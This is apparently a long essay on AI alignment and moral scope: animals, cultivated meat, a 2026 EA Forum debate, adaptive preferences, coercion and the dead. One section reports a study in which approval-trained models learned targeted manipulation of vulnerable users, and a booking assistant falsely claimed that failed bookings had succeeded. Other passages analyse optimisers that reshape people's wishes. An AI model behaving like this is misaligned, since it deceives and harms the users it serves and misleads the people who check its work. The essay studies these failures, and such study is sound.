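|---|---|---|
| AI solves the remaining science | 95% | 95% |
| Factories can make it affordably on a large scale | 85% | 81% |
| Regulators work much faster | 50% | 40% |
| Political opposition eases | 40% | 16% |
| Consumers accept the product | 70% | 11% |

Regulation and politics are the main obstacles to cultivated meat. By the spring of 2026, eight US states had banned it, five of them permanently. Rethink Priorities reports that Italy and Hungary have banned it too. In the European Union, four member states can block the approval of a new food if they have more than 35% of the population. Italy, Austria and France have about 30%, and in 2024 they led a group of 14 states that raised concerns about the safety of cultivated meat.

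Consumers may also resist cultivated meat for reasons that better technology wouldn't remove. In a 2024 survey of Americans who were unlikely to try it, 37% said they preferred ordinary meat, 36% didn't consider it natural and 26% wanted to help farmers. Only 25% expected to dislike the taste or texture. But in one experiment, people rated a burger's taste higher when they wrongly believed it was cultivated.

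Religious rules also affect whether people would accept cultivated meat. *TAI-driven clean meat won't solve the problem but changes movement strategy anyway*, another post from the debate, points out that as many as two billion people might refuse it if it weren't halal. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a leading authority on Islamic law, approved cultivated meat with conditions in May 2025.

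Investment in cultivated meat companies fell from about $1 billion in 2021 to $74 million in 2025. Rethink Priorities expects AI to help with the biology over the next five years, and to help least with hostility from politicians and consumers. Conventional meat companies can use the same AI tools, and they have more data and money.

But multiplying the five probabilities assumes that the steps are independent and that each can succeed or fail only once. A government can repeal a ban, and may face pressure to do so if its neighbours gain jobs from the industry. McKay also limited her analysis to AI at roughly the level of human experts, in a world where regulators and voters behave much as they do now. A superintelligence might persuade them or make them irrelevant. If the two political steps were certain, her other three probabilities would multiply to 57%.

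Cultivated meat may not replace farmed animals even if it becomes cheaper. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* argues that with very advanced technology, farmed and cultivated meat would cost about the same, and almost nothing compared with people's incomes. Animals use some of their feed to grow bones and to think, which should make cultivated meat cheaper, but this waste is much smaller for small animals. Shrimp need less than two kilograms of feed for each kilogram they grow. If shoppers are so rich that neither price matters, they will buy whichever meat they prefer, and the animals' protection will again depend on human concern.

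Dickens thinks a superintelligence would invent cheap synthetic meat. He finds it harder to say what the superintelligence would do when people want nature to exist but the animals in it suffer. Cultivated meat would not protect the frogs in the wetland, which are at risk because people could use the land for something else.

### The 2026 debate

EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, held a debate from 23 to 29 March 2026 on the statement "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks. An earlier wording of the statement included "probably", which the organisers took to mean a chance of at least 70%. Toby Tremlett, who ran the debate, deliberately left "AGI" and "goes well" undefined, but specified that "animals" meant nonhuman animals to signal that the debate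 wasn't mainly about digital minds.

The forum published the final vote as a chart showing where each voter stood between disagreement and agreement. Steven Rouk, a commenter, saw "a bit of a majority" on the side of disagreement. He also saw one cluster of people who mostly disagreed, another who slightly agreed, and a large gap where people who mostly agreed would have been. The voters chose to take part and came from a movement with an unusual interest in both AI and animals, so the result is weak evidence of what experts or the public think, and the reasons people gave are more useful.

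#### Eckerström Liedholm's 30%

Eckerström Liedholm started at 50%, the estimate of someone who knew nothing about the matter, and lowered it to about 30%, mainly because he thinks indifference to animals is close to a feature of current alignment work. If developers define alignment as capturing the average of present human values, an AI that ignores animals can still count as aligned.

He also worries about lock-in, where a set of values is fixed so that later generations can't change it. People might come to care about more animals once they had more wealth and leisure, but only if the AI still allowed values to change. He expects AGI within about five to 25 years, which leaves little time to change values before then.

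He sees two ways things could go well for animals. People's values could keep improving after AGI arrives, or animals could benefit by accident, for example if cultivated meat turned out to be cheaper. He expects accidental improvements to fall well short of the best an AI could do for animals.

His definitions make a low number more likely. He counts AGI as going well for humans if they end up at least as well off as they are now. He counts it as going well for animals only if their good experiences outweigh their bad ones and the balance is meaningfully better than today. A future that left humans and animals as well off as they are now would therefore count as going well for humans but not for animals.

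#### Dickens's 70%

Dickens divided the future into five possibilities. He gave a 40% chance that misaligned AI kills everyone, and 15% to each of the others:

- Alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and something like current techniques works.
- AI takes a long time to arrive.
- Humanity decides together not to build superintelligence.
- Nothing dramatic happens, perhaps because his whole way of thinking about the subject is wrong.

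If AI is slow to arrive or people choose to wait, he thinks there is time to find a deep solution such as CEV, which he gives an 80% chance of being good for animals. If current techniques work, he gives them 50%, because he sees no strong reason to favour either answer. The chance that an aligned superintelligence is good for animals is then

(0.30 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.50) / (0.30 + 0.15) = 0.315 / 0.45 = 0.70

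The result depends on his belief that a deep solution is twice as likely as an easy one. Swapping those two probabilities in the same formula gives 60%. The result also assumes that people who gain more time use it to solve alignment, which they might not. The 70% applies only if alignment succeeds. Across all the futures he considered, the chance of an aligned superintelligence that is good for animals is about 32%.

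Dickens wrote that he had no central thesis and was close to total ignorance. He voted exactly in the middle on whether the chance was at least 70%.

He also believes, independently of his numbers, that the techniques most likely to produce a safe superintelligence are also most likely to be good for animals, because they are designed to work out what is right instead of copying what people currently want. AI would then tend to be either good or bad for everybody. But most researchers are working on the other techniques, so if humanity survives, it may well be through methods that serve people and neglect animals.

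#### Kankyoku's 70%

Aidan Kankyoku, an animal advocate, also settled on about 70%. He is hopeful partly because he expects that a future without transformative AI would have more factory farms in 2100 than today, with slightly better conditions. He also thinks that giving weight to animal suffering follows from basic fairness and consistency, so an AI that learned general moral principles well might reach that conclusion without specific training.

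He nevertheless argued that 70% is far too low to be reassuring. Many people who work on AI safety would say there is a 70% chance that AGI goes well for humans, and they treat the other 30% as an emergency. Multiplying the two 70% figures gives a 49% chance that it goes well for animals. He said that even at 90%, the remaining risk would justify work specifically on animals.

Beth Barnes, of the AI testing organisation METR, once partly persuaded him that such work could backfire. If animal advocates lobbied AI companies to train their conclusions into models, every other interest group could do the same, and most of those groups have more power. He returned to supporting specific training after looking at how unreliably language models apply general principles.

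#### Buhler's refusal to estimate

Jim Buhler voted 0% for the statement but did not believe the opposite. He explained in Tremlett's discussion thread that many considerations on each side could reverse the answer, that everybody has surely missed some of them, and that weighing the rest requires judgement calls that are probably no better than chance.

Buhler argues that without people in control there would be almost no animal farming, so preventing an AI from wiping people out means more suffering on farms, at least for a while. Human survival would be good for animals overall only if it helped wild animals more than it harmed farmed ones. That might happen if people deliberately improved wild animals' lives, or if they happened to reduce wild animal numbers and those animals' lives are bad, which is disputed. Buhler found no good reason to expect either. Another writer had put the chance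 that humans would accidentally benefit wild animals at 65%, but Buhler saw no reason to prefer 65% to 37%.

His scepticism is easier to accept for wild animals than for farmed ones, because arguments about farmed animals can at least draw on trends in prices, laws and attitudes. But people with human abilities produced those trends, and they might not continue once there is a superintelligence.

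Buhler also made a different comparison from the others, asking whether animals do better if humans keep control than if AI replaces humanity. Eckerström Liedholm compared the future with the present. If AGI closed every factory farm after 30 years and left wild animals alone, farmed animals would be better off than they are now. By Buhler's comparison, they would be better off still if a hostile AI killed the farmers in the first year, assuming it didn't keep the farms running.

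Peter Wildeford pointed out another ambiguity. The statement could mean that whatever makes AI good for people also makes it good for animals. He doubted this would be true if developers align AI by having it imitate the values of 2025. Or it could mean only that animals tend to do well in the futures where people do. He found this more plausible because rapid growth would probably move society away from factory farming. He took a middle position to hedge between the two readings.

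### What developers ask their models to weigh

The estimates from the debate depend heavily on what developers train their systems to value, which some developers publish. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution, and in early 2026 it added "Welfare of animals and of all sentient beings" to a list of values that Claude should weigh when they conflict. The other items concern people, and the list is in no particular order. Kankyoku knew of no public evidence that a leading developer had deliberately trained a model to consider animal welfare before then. OpenAI bases its counterpart, the Model Spec, on its mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity.

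The line requires Claude to consider animals' welfare whether or not the user cares about it, but doesn't give that welfare any particular weight. Dickens guessed that an AI trained this way wouldn't ban factory farming against the wishes of the people it answers to. He also doubted that anyone should want it to, since an AI that acts drastically on its own ethical views could be catastrophic if those views were even slightly wrong.

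Animal advocates face an awkward choice between an AI that acts on its own values and one that obeys people. The first keeps animals safe only if developers get those values right, and the second only as far as the people in charge want it to.

Eckerström Liedholm favours a modest approach like Anthropic's. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, persuaded him by arguing that fixed rules can teach a model the wrong lesson, because it learns to follow them even when it can recognise that the result is bad. A rule that Claude must never help plan a meal containing meat might also annoy so many users that Anthropic would drop the rule.

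Most work on AI ethics does not mention animals. Eckerström Liedholm reports that the philosopher Peter Singer and the researcher Yip Fai Tse reviewed about 70 ethical guidelines and policy documents on AI and found only two that explicitly mentioned animal welfare. They also reviewed about 70 university courses on the ethics of AI and computing. None discussed AI's effects on animals, though one covered wildlife preservation. Singer and Tse did this work before Anthropic added its line.

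In *AI Alignment: The Case for Including Animals*, Singer, Tse and their co-authors argue that we should prevent harm to animals where this requires no significant sacrifice. This principle asks for less than equal consideration, and many people who eat meat could agree to it. It would also have a large effect if a superintelligence made most things cheap, since few harms to animals would then require a significant sacrifice to prevent. The wetland would be safe under this principle as long as people could get what they wanted from it somewhere else.

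### What tests of language models show

Researchers have begun to measure how much concern for animals current models show in their answers. Hagendorff and colleagues found in 2023 that several kinds of AI system had picked up cultural biases against certain animals. Eckerström Liedholm isn't surprised, because developers train models on human writing and then adjust them to suit human raters.

AnimalHarmBench tests models on questions involving animals and scores how much their answers would tend to harm the animals. CompassionBench, from the group Compassion in Machine Learning, compares models by their concern for the welfare of sentient beings. Claude's scores on AnimalHarmBench rose markedly from version 4.5 to version 4.6, and Anthropic added the line about animals between those versions. Kankyoku's team also ran its own audits, in which a simulated user argued with the model. Claude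 4.6 kept expressing concern for animals, while the Gemini and DeepSeek models it tested tended to stop as soon as the user pushed back.

At first Kankyoku thought that a few words in the constitution might have caused this. After more research, he now thinks the more likely cause is that Anthropic trains Claude to have its own values, whereas most other companies concentrate on making models follow instructions. More capable models have since replaced all of these models.

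A model can also give compassionate answers about animals but fail to take them into account when carrying out a task. Gu and colleagues tested four leading models in 2025 and found that a small change in a question's format could often reverse which option a model chose. Jasmine Brazilek tested AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions, to see whether they would take animals into account without a reminder. EA Forum's *AGI & Animals Debate Week* (2026) lists her results under the title *Your AI Travel agent would book you a bullfight*.

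Failures like this are probably the most informative results. An agent that doesn't consider harm to a bull when it books a holiday gives no reason to expect that a more powerful agent with the same training would consider harm to frogs when it plans a reservoir.

High scores are harder to interpret because the tests cover situations in which a model can do very little. They can show that a model gives animals some weight, but not how it would trade their welfare against human benefits once it could reshape the land. In the land example, valuing nature 99% as much as human use saved no extra land. A model with that objective could still express concern for animals in nearly every conversation. To find out whether it would keep the wetland, testers would have to ask what it would do with the last wetland as well as the first, and they would need some reason to believe the answer.

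## People whose wishes were coerced and people who would be coerced

A goal that counts only human wishes can fail people as well as animals. Some people ask for little because they are afraid or have learned to expect little, and an optimiser that accepts their wishes without question will give them little. An optimiser might also find it easier to change what people want than to provide it, or it might force a few people to serve many others.

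### Wishes shaped by deprivation

In the fable of the fox and the grapes, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster, in *Sour grapes* (1983, reissued 2016), called wishes like this adaptive preferences, wishes that people adjust to what they think they can get. A utilitarian who judges outcomes by how far people get what they want would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox. But the fox thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his opinion is a poor reason for keeping them from him.

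In *The Standard of Living* (1985), the economist Amartya Sen described a person who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made satisfied with life. Sen accepted that happiness is valuable, but denied that this person is doing well just because he is happy.

In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum gives real examples from India. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and never promoted them. Her husband spent his earnings on himself, while she supported the children and did all the housework. She didn't protest, because she thought this was simply how things were, and she didn't think anybody had wronged her. Vasanti stayed for years with a violent husband. She always thought the violence was bad, but saw it as part of a woman's lot.

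A woman who keeps quiet out of fear still wants something better, and might say so to someone she trusted. Jayamma apparently had no such hidden wish. John Stuart Mill thought men had deliberately used education to keep women from forming one, because they wanted "not a forced slave but a willing one".

Adapting to circumstances can also be healthy. Nussbaum once wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and she thinks people are usually better off for dropping such hopes. Elster's definition covers her case because it concerns only how a wish arose, not whether the person is doing well, as LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* points out. But it applies only to people who give up something they once wanted, and Jayamma had apparently never hoped for equal pay. Sen's account is broader and includes people who have learned over a lifetime to expect little. Nussbaum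 argues that we can tell harmful adaptation from the healthy kind only if we have some view of what people are entitled to. People have a right to fair pay, as Jayamma did, but not to be opera stars.

### What a system would learn from these wishes

Many AI systems infer what people want from what they choose. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common model, in which the probability of a choice c is

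P(c) ∝ exp(β × U(c))

where U(c) is the value that the person expects from the choice, and β measures how reliably they choose what is best for them. Suppose that a worker at the kiln could complain on each of 100 paydays, and does so on five. With β set to 1, the model infers that silence is worth ln(95/5), or about 2.9 units, more to her than complaining. It gives the same figure whether she is content, resigned or afraid of losing her job.

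More data on people's behaviour wouldn't show whether they are doing what they want or acting out of fear or habit. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that behaviour alone can't even rule out the hypothesis that people are trying to get as little of what they want as possible. A system has to start with some assumptions about how people make mistakes, and these could include the effects of fear and habit.

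Ratings can mislead a system just as badly. Nussbaum reports an example from Sen, a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Among widowers, 45.6% described their health as ill or indifferent. Only 2.5% of widows did, although widows tended to be especially deprived of food and health care. If the two groups were the same size and an optimiser assigned doctors in proportion to complaints, widowers would get about 95% of the doctors.

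A system that learned from text would have more information, since it could read Mill and Nussbaum as well as the traditions they criticised. But text also contains a lot of praise for submissive wives, and the system's training would determine which views it followed. Gabriel warned that an AI that relies on people's preferences could act on data that reflects entrenched discrimination.

A system that maximised satisfaction might work to keep people resigned to deprivation. Nussbaum met severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. They hadn't thought of themselves as malnourished until a government programme taught them about health and their rights. They became much more discontented and demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor. A system maximising their satisfaction would have had a reason to cancel the programme, unless it expected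 the improvements to make up for the discontent.

### Three remedies and the charge of paternalism

One remedy is to use idealised wishes. The economist John Harsanyi proposed counting people's "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed repeatedly exposing desires to the facts, without value judgements, and keeping those that survived.

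Nussbaum doubts that either method can work without assuming values of its own. For Jayamma, a suitable state of mind would presumably include a sense of her own worth, which already implies a view about how people should live. Brandt thought his method would remove the contempt people learn for rubbish collectors, because a child who had never been taught it wouldn't feel it. But such a child might not be averse to cruelty or love free speech either.

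CEV faces the same difficulty. It changes its model of each person towards the kind of person they wish to be, so its model of a woman who had learned to see submission as her ideal could become more submissive. The added knowledge might have the opposite effect, but nobody knows which effect would be stronger. Idealisation can also be criticised as paternalistic, because the system overrules what she says in favour of what an imaginary version of her would say. Fred, in Yudkowsky's example, would see his mistake as soon as he opened the wrong box, but Jayamma might never agree that she had made one.

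Another remedy is an objective list of goods. Nussbaum thinks every society should guarantee certain central capabilities, such as literacy, political liberty and safety from violence, whether or not people ask for them. Critics ask what right anyone has to tell women what is good for them. Nussbaum answers that her list guarantees options without requiring anyone to use them. She describes Hamida Khala, a Pakistani Muslim who regretted giving up the veil but opposed a campaign to make it compulsory.

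Nussbaum also observes that people who gain these capabilities rarely want to give them up. Women who learn to read, for instance, don't wish they were illiterate again. This is fairly good evidence that the list reflects more than her own taste. It would be much weaker evidence in a world run by a superintelligence that could make people want to keep anything it gave them.

*Positive Alignment* tries to avoid paternalism by requiring consent. People may authorise a system to help them live up to their own deeper goals, but the system may not choose those goals for them. This works well for someone who wants help to stop smoking, but less well for Jayamma, who might never have asked for help, since she didn't think anything was wrong.

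Designers could instead discount wishes shaped by mistreatment. Nussbaum thinks a habitual preference to go without something on her list of central capabilities should carry no weight. But deleting Jayamma's acceptance of low pay would not make the system raise her pay, so designers would need to replace that wish with such a list or an idealised wish. Discounting can also be an especially insulting form of paternalism, because it silences people on the ground that others have mistreated them. Nussbaum notes that privileged people's wishes adapt too, since they get used to others looking after them. A fair rule would have to discount some of their wishes as well.

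### Changing wishes instead of meeting them

Suppose an optimiser has 100 units of resources, and its objective counts the people who have what they want. It costs 1 unit to give a person what they want, so the optimiser can satisfy 100 people. Altering a person so that they want what they already have costs 0.1 units, so for the same 100 units it can alter 1,000 people. The second plan scores ten times as high. (If the objective were average satisfaction, removing unhappy people would raise the score too.)

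The second plan would score nothing if the objective used people's wishes from before the optimiser altered them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formally studied which wishes an objective should use. In the standard model of AI decision-making, a fixed function R(s, a, s′) gives the reward for taking action a in state s and ending up in state s′. Carroll and colleagues replaced R with R_θ, where θ is the person's current preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the state.

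In their main example, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them, and he scores the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores each new theory at +100. Over three steps, the AI earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which is more than it would earn by leaving him alone. If the AI plans for more than two steps, it will always convert him.

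Carroll and colleagues proved a more general version of this. Suppose a person can be in either of two mental states, and an AI can move them permanently from the first to the second. If the average reward per step can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, an AI that maximises the person's reward as they feel it at each moment will make the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. For example, suppose a person gets 1 unit of satisfaction a day now and would get 1.1 after a change that causes a one-time loss of 1,000 units. The daily gain would make up for that loss after 10,000 days, or about 27 years, so a superintelligence that planned for centuries would make the change.

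One paper compared eight proposals for which version of a person should judge what the AI does, and found problems with all of them.

| Who judges | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The AI converts Bob |
| The person at the end | The AI is free to change them first |
| The person at the start | The AI can hold them to wishes they would have outgrown |
| The person they would have become without the AI | The AI can't help them to grow beyond that |
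| The person at each moment, with a ban on influence | The AI can do very little |
| The person now, ignoring the future | Clickbait still pays |
| One privileged version, as in CEV | Somebody has to choose the version |
| Every version, with none worse off than if the AI did nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

Going by the person's original wishes can still lead the AI to change them, even though this approach sounds safest. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that serves this ambition pushes him into becoming a poet. He then hates the life, but the AI keeps him in it because his earlier self would have wanted it to.

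Carroll and colleagues also point out that the mathematics doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. Bob's story would have the same structure if he had disliked lessons and come to love learning. Vasanti also changed, coming to see herself as someone with rights, and she now helps other battered women go to the police. A ban on all influence would rule out the programme in Andhra Pradesh along with the conspiracy theories.

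### What happened when researchers trained models on approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training produces this kind of manipulation. They trained small language models to earn approval from simulated users. One model, acting as a therapist, learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who rewarded it for doing so. When only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, it learned to identify them and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. A booking assistant learned to tell users it had made their bookings when the booking tool had failed.

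Adding safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but made the models score better on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce targeted manipulation without anyone intending it, but not how often this happens with real users, because the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour.

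These models mostly exploited wishes and weaknesses that users already had. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a personalised model could go further and gradually shift its users' wishes towards its own objectives. The paper calls this "preference laundering" because the system would still appear to serve the user.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI will influence what people want and propose limits on that influence. It should not put people's urges, goals and values in conflict by more than a fixed amount, and people should endorse the result in retrospect. Neither test would catch the worst cases, because Bob would endorse his conversion afterwards and someone who has completely resigned herself may feel very little inner conflict. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation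 and want people's beliefs to stay grounded in evidence. These limits would protect Bob better, but someone has to decide where to set them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow norms suited to their roles, negotiated by everyone with a stake, instead of treating preferences as the target. A good assistant doesn't manipulate the person it works for, however satisfied that person would be afterwards. This seems to explain better what is wrong with converting Bob. But people like Jayamma would have to take part in the negotiation, and they might ask for too little there as well.

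### Forcing a few people to serve many

An optimiser could also coerce people without changing their wishes. Suppose it can force one man into hard labour, which lowers his welfare by 500 units and raises the welfare of 1,000 other people by 1 unit each. Total welfare rises by 500 units, so an optimiser that maximises the total will force him to work.

John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons. A person can sensibly accept a painful operation for better health later, because the same person gets the benefit, but the labourer gets nothing in return for his 500 units. Robert Nozick added in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that there is no larger social being whose gain could make up for the labourer's loss, only other people who benefit at his expense.

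Utilitarians can reply that they do treat people as separate, since they count the man's loss in full. If the optimiser leaves him alone, 1,000 other separate people go without something, and they could ask why their losses don't count. This reply is stronger when the benefits are large, such as saving lives, than when each person gains only a slightly cheaper house.

Utilitarians also argue that forced labour rarely raises the total, because it frightens everyone who might be next and people with the power to impose it tend to abuse that power. Mill, a utilitarian, defended liberty partly because it serves people's permanent interests. But a superintelligence might predict the effects accurately and hide what it was doing, so the practical arguments would protect people less. It could also make the man content with his work, like the willing slave Mill described, and a sum of satisfaction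 would then no longer include his loss.

Harsanyi tried to block some of these results by leaving antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, out of the sum. As Nussbaum explains, he thought that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards others and makes everyone a member of one moral community. In his view, a malicious person remains a member, but the hostile part of their personality has no claim to be counted.

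If the 1,000 people gained their units from watching the man suffer, Harsanyi's rule would remove their gains, and forcing him would lower the total by 500. The rule would also exclude the fanatics' wish to punish heretics. But it would leave the 1,000 people's gains in place if they only wanted cheap bricks, because that wish isn't malicious. The optimiser needn't be malicious either. The rule could also harm victims, because Harsanyi's list includes resentment, which a worker might come to feel towards her employer. Somebody would have to decide whether her anger was antisocial or justified.

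People can also want to interfere with one another without malice. Sen's example is a prude who doesn't want his neighbour to read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Sen proved that no rule for combining preferences can always follow unanimous wishes and always leave people some private choices, whatever people want. Designers who want to protect those choices must therefore be willing to sometimes override a preference that everyone shares.

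### Whether a price on autonomy prevents coercion

Designers could treat autonomy as one more good and subtract a penalty p each time the system alters or coerces someone. In the 100-unit example, altering 1,000 people then scores 1,000 × (1 − p), while satisfying 100 people without altering them still scores 100. The second plan scores higher only if p is above 0.9.

That protection depends on how many units it takes to alter each person. Suppose the designers choose a penalty of 0.95, and the optimiser then finds a way to alter people using 0.01 units each. It can alter 10,000 people, for a score of 10,000 × 0.05 = 500, and manipulation again gives the higher score. A penalty of 1 or more would solve this problem, because the penalty for altering someone would be at least as large as the amount their satisfaction adds.

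A finite penalty for coercing a labourer would not protect him, because the optimiser would still coerce him if enough other people gained. If the penalty were 1 million units, for example, it would coerce him when 2 million people gained 1 unit each. An absolute rule would forbid this however many people gained, though designers would still have to define coercion. Maximising autonomy can even give the optimiser a reason to coerce people. For instance, it might imprison one innocent person if that would stop a gang from enslaving two others.

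The system would also need a way to measure autonomy. If it asked people whether they had freely chosen their lives, it could raise the score by changing their answers.

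## Whether the dead count

A superintelligence can't manipulate the dead or force them to work, but many left wishes about what should happen after they died. CEV, Yudkowsky's proposal to follow people's idealised wishes, starts only from people who are alive. Whether it neglects the dead depends on whether they still have interests.

Suppose the ecologist who loves the wetland is dying, and her brother promises her never to let anyone drain it. A year after her death he sells it to a developer. A rival then publishes a false claim that she invented her frog counts. Nobody else knew about the promise, and nobody alive minds the slander. It isn't obvious that either man has harmed her.

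### Epicurus's argument

The Greek philosopher Epicurus held that death is nothing to us, because it hasn't come while we exist, and we don't exist once it has come. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) reconstructs the argument in detail. Its main premises are:

1. An event can harm a person only if it affects her at some time.
2. It can affect her only by causing some change in her.
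3. Nothing can cause a change in her while she doesn't exist.
4. She doesn't exist once she is dead.
5. Nothing can cause a change in her before it happens.

The sale can't affect the ecologist after her death, because she no longer exists. It can't affect her before her death either, because it hasn't happened yet. So it never harms her, and neither does the slander or being dead.

Epicurus's argument that being dead is harmless doesn't cover dying, which happens to a living person. To show that losing her life is also harmless, he needed the premise that only what causes suffering can harm us. An optimiser that accepted this premise would find no harm in killing everybody painlessly in their sleep.

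### What death takes away

In *Death*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel (1970) argued that we object to losing life, not to being dead. Bach had more of the good of being alive than Schubert, because he lived longer. But Shakespeare hasn't suffered more death than Proust, although he died three centuries earlier.

Philosophers usually measure what someone loses by dying by comparing the life they had with the life they would have had. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Hilda dies at 25 after a life worth 250 units. Had she lived, she would have had 25 more good years, worth another 250, and then five bad ones, worth −50. Her life would have been worth 450, so she lost 200 by dying. If all 30 years would have been agony, dying would have been good for her. A loss can also harm someone who doesn't feel it, as when a coma makes them miss a good week.

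It is hard to say when Hilda suffers this loss. One answer is that she need not suffer it at any particular time, because her death makes her life as a whole worse without making any moment of it worse.

But this comparison doesn't help the ecologist if only pleasure and pain matter, because her life contains the same amount of each whether or not her brother keeps his promise. In the notation of the wetland case, a dead person's h is fixed. An optimiser that adds up experiences can therefore leave the dead out of its sum without changing its choices. Leaving out the frogs does affect its choices, because their welfare can still change.

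### The broken promise and the slander

George Pitcher and Joel Feinberg argued in 1984 that events after a person's death can harm that person. Franchitti's *I Owe It to Her* quotes Pitcher's statement of the difficulty, that the dead are at most "so much dust". Pitcher answered that the victim is the person who was once alive. Hauskeller (2017) explains that Pitcher argued first that we can wrong the dead, which fewer people dispute, and then that we can harm them.

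Pitcher thought the slander makes it true that, while the ecologist was alive, the reputation she cared about was going to be ruined, but that it doesn't reach back in time and change her. Similarly, if someone dies believing that a friend will win next year's election and the friend loses, the belief was false, although the result changes nothing in the dead person's brain.

Nagel similarly thought that a misfortune such as betrayal can happen to someone who never experiences it, even after their death. In his view, breaking a deathbed promise therefore injures the person who died.

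Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead* objects that this reasoning should also work in the other direction. Suppose a king's economic policies in 1900 cause Mrs White's laundromat to fail in 2020. By this reasoning, he thwarted her interests before she had any. A defender could reply that interests must exist before anyone can thwart them, but then presumably the person must exist too, and the ecologist no longer does. The king's policies eventually affect Mrs White while she is alive, as a bomb with a 150-year timer would affect its victims. The sale of the wetland never affects the ecologist while she is alive, so her case is harder to make than Mrs White's.

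The disagreement is mostly about whether something can harm us if we never experience it. Many people think that a woman whose husband secretly despises her has a worse life than she believes, even if he hides it perfectly. Anyone who agrees has little reason to think that such harms stop at death. Someone who thinks only experience matters will deny that the woman or the dead are harmed.

Luper (2004) points out in *Posthumous harm* that if events after death don't harm us, it would be irrational to care what becomes of our reputations or projects. There would also be a strong case for letting others ignore our instructions about our property. The living would still have a reason to honour wills, since most of them want others to honour their own. But this reason doesn't apply to a promise that nobody else knows about, and a superintelligence could presumably break many promises secretly.

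The brother may have acted wrongly by breaking his word, even if he harmed nobody. An objective that measures only welfare would not count that wrong.

If Pitcher is right, a slander is no less serious a hundred years after the ecologist's death than a week after it, because the victim in both cases is the woman as she was when alive. The dead outnumber the living by more than ten to one, so an optimiser that gave their wishes equal weight would have to consider a very large number of them.

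### Leaving the dead out of CEV

The essayist Brian Tomasik wrote in *CEV* that the choice of whose minds to include is totally arbitrary. He asked why CEV leaves out dead humans and people who might have been born but weren't. He later became more sympathetic to the spirit of CEV as a compromise between people with different values. A commenter replied that the result wouldn't be wholly arbitrary, because extrapolating and reconciling people's wishes rules out many sets of values, no matter which people are included.

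Arbital says that two of its reasons for excluding animals don't apply to the dead. Some of the dead, such as the mathematician I. J. Good, contributed to AI, and their extrapolated wishes would probably be less alien to us than an animal's. Arbital excludes the dead instead because counting only living people is simpler. The physicist Leo Szilard, for example, can't object if the designers leave him out. As with animals, the living could still decide on reflection to include him.

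This is a good reason to expect no trouble from Szilard, but it doesn't show that leaving him out is fair. A commenter on Arbital's page lists several plausible rules, including equal weight for every human who has ever lived, and doubts that any of them stands out enough to end the argument.

Three other replies are available:

- **The system can't affect the dead.** This is Epicurus's argument again, and it fails if Pitcher is right. Even if it succeeds, it shows only that the dead have nothing to lose, and someone might still think their views worth hearing.
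- **Their values live on in other people.** This is true of Plato, whom people still read, and of parents who taught their children what they believed. But Tomasik notes that accidents of history determine whose values are common today. There are many Catholics, for instance, partly because their religion discouraged birth control. A people destroyed by conquest or disease may have left nobody to carry on its values, so this reply is weakest for those who suffered most.
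- **Past moralities would drag the result down.** Arbital imagines the ancient Greeks telling a superintelligence to aim for glorious deaths in battle. With an equal vote for everyone who has ever lived, the living would have less than a tenth of the votes.

The worry about past moralities raises a problem for CEV itself. Some of its supporters expect a good extrapolation to reach much the same result from the ancient Greeks' values as from ours. If so, including the dead would make little difference. Otherwise, the result depends on who happens to be alive when the system starts, and people in 2300 may regret our influence as much as we would regret the Greeks'.

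Counting the dead would also be difficult in practice, because most of them left no writing. A system that had to infer a Bronze Age farmer's wishes from bones and pots would be making most of them up. Including the dead also might not help the frogs, since many past people spent their lives draining marshes for farmland.

### Whether past wishes still bind

A system that satisfies preferences also has to decide what to do with a wish once nobody holds it any more. Derek Parfit pointed out that some wishes are conditional on our still having them later. If I want to swim when the moon rises, I probably want to swim only if I still feel like it then. Other wishes have no such condition. Parfit imagined meeting a stranger on a train and wanting her to succeed in life, knowing that he would never see her again and would soon stop thinking about her.

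If death is the end of us, our wishes about what happens afterwards can't depend on our still having them. Parfit considered someone who wants Venice to survive. If a flood destroys the city after he dies, that may not make his life any worse, because the wish wasn't about his life. But if he spent 50 years trying to save Venice, the flood means that his life's work was in vain. Parfit thought it defensible either to say that this made the man's life go less well or to deny it. The ecologist's case is similar if she spent her career protecting the wetland.

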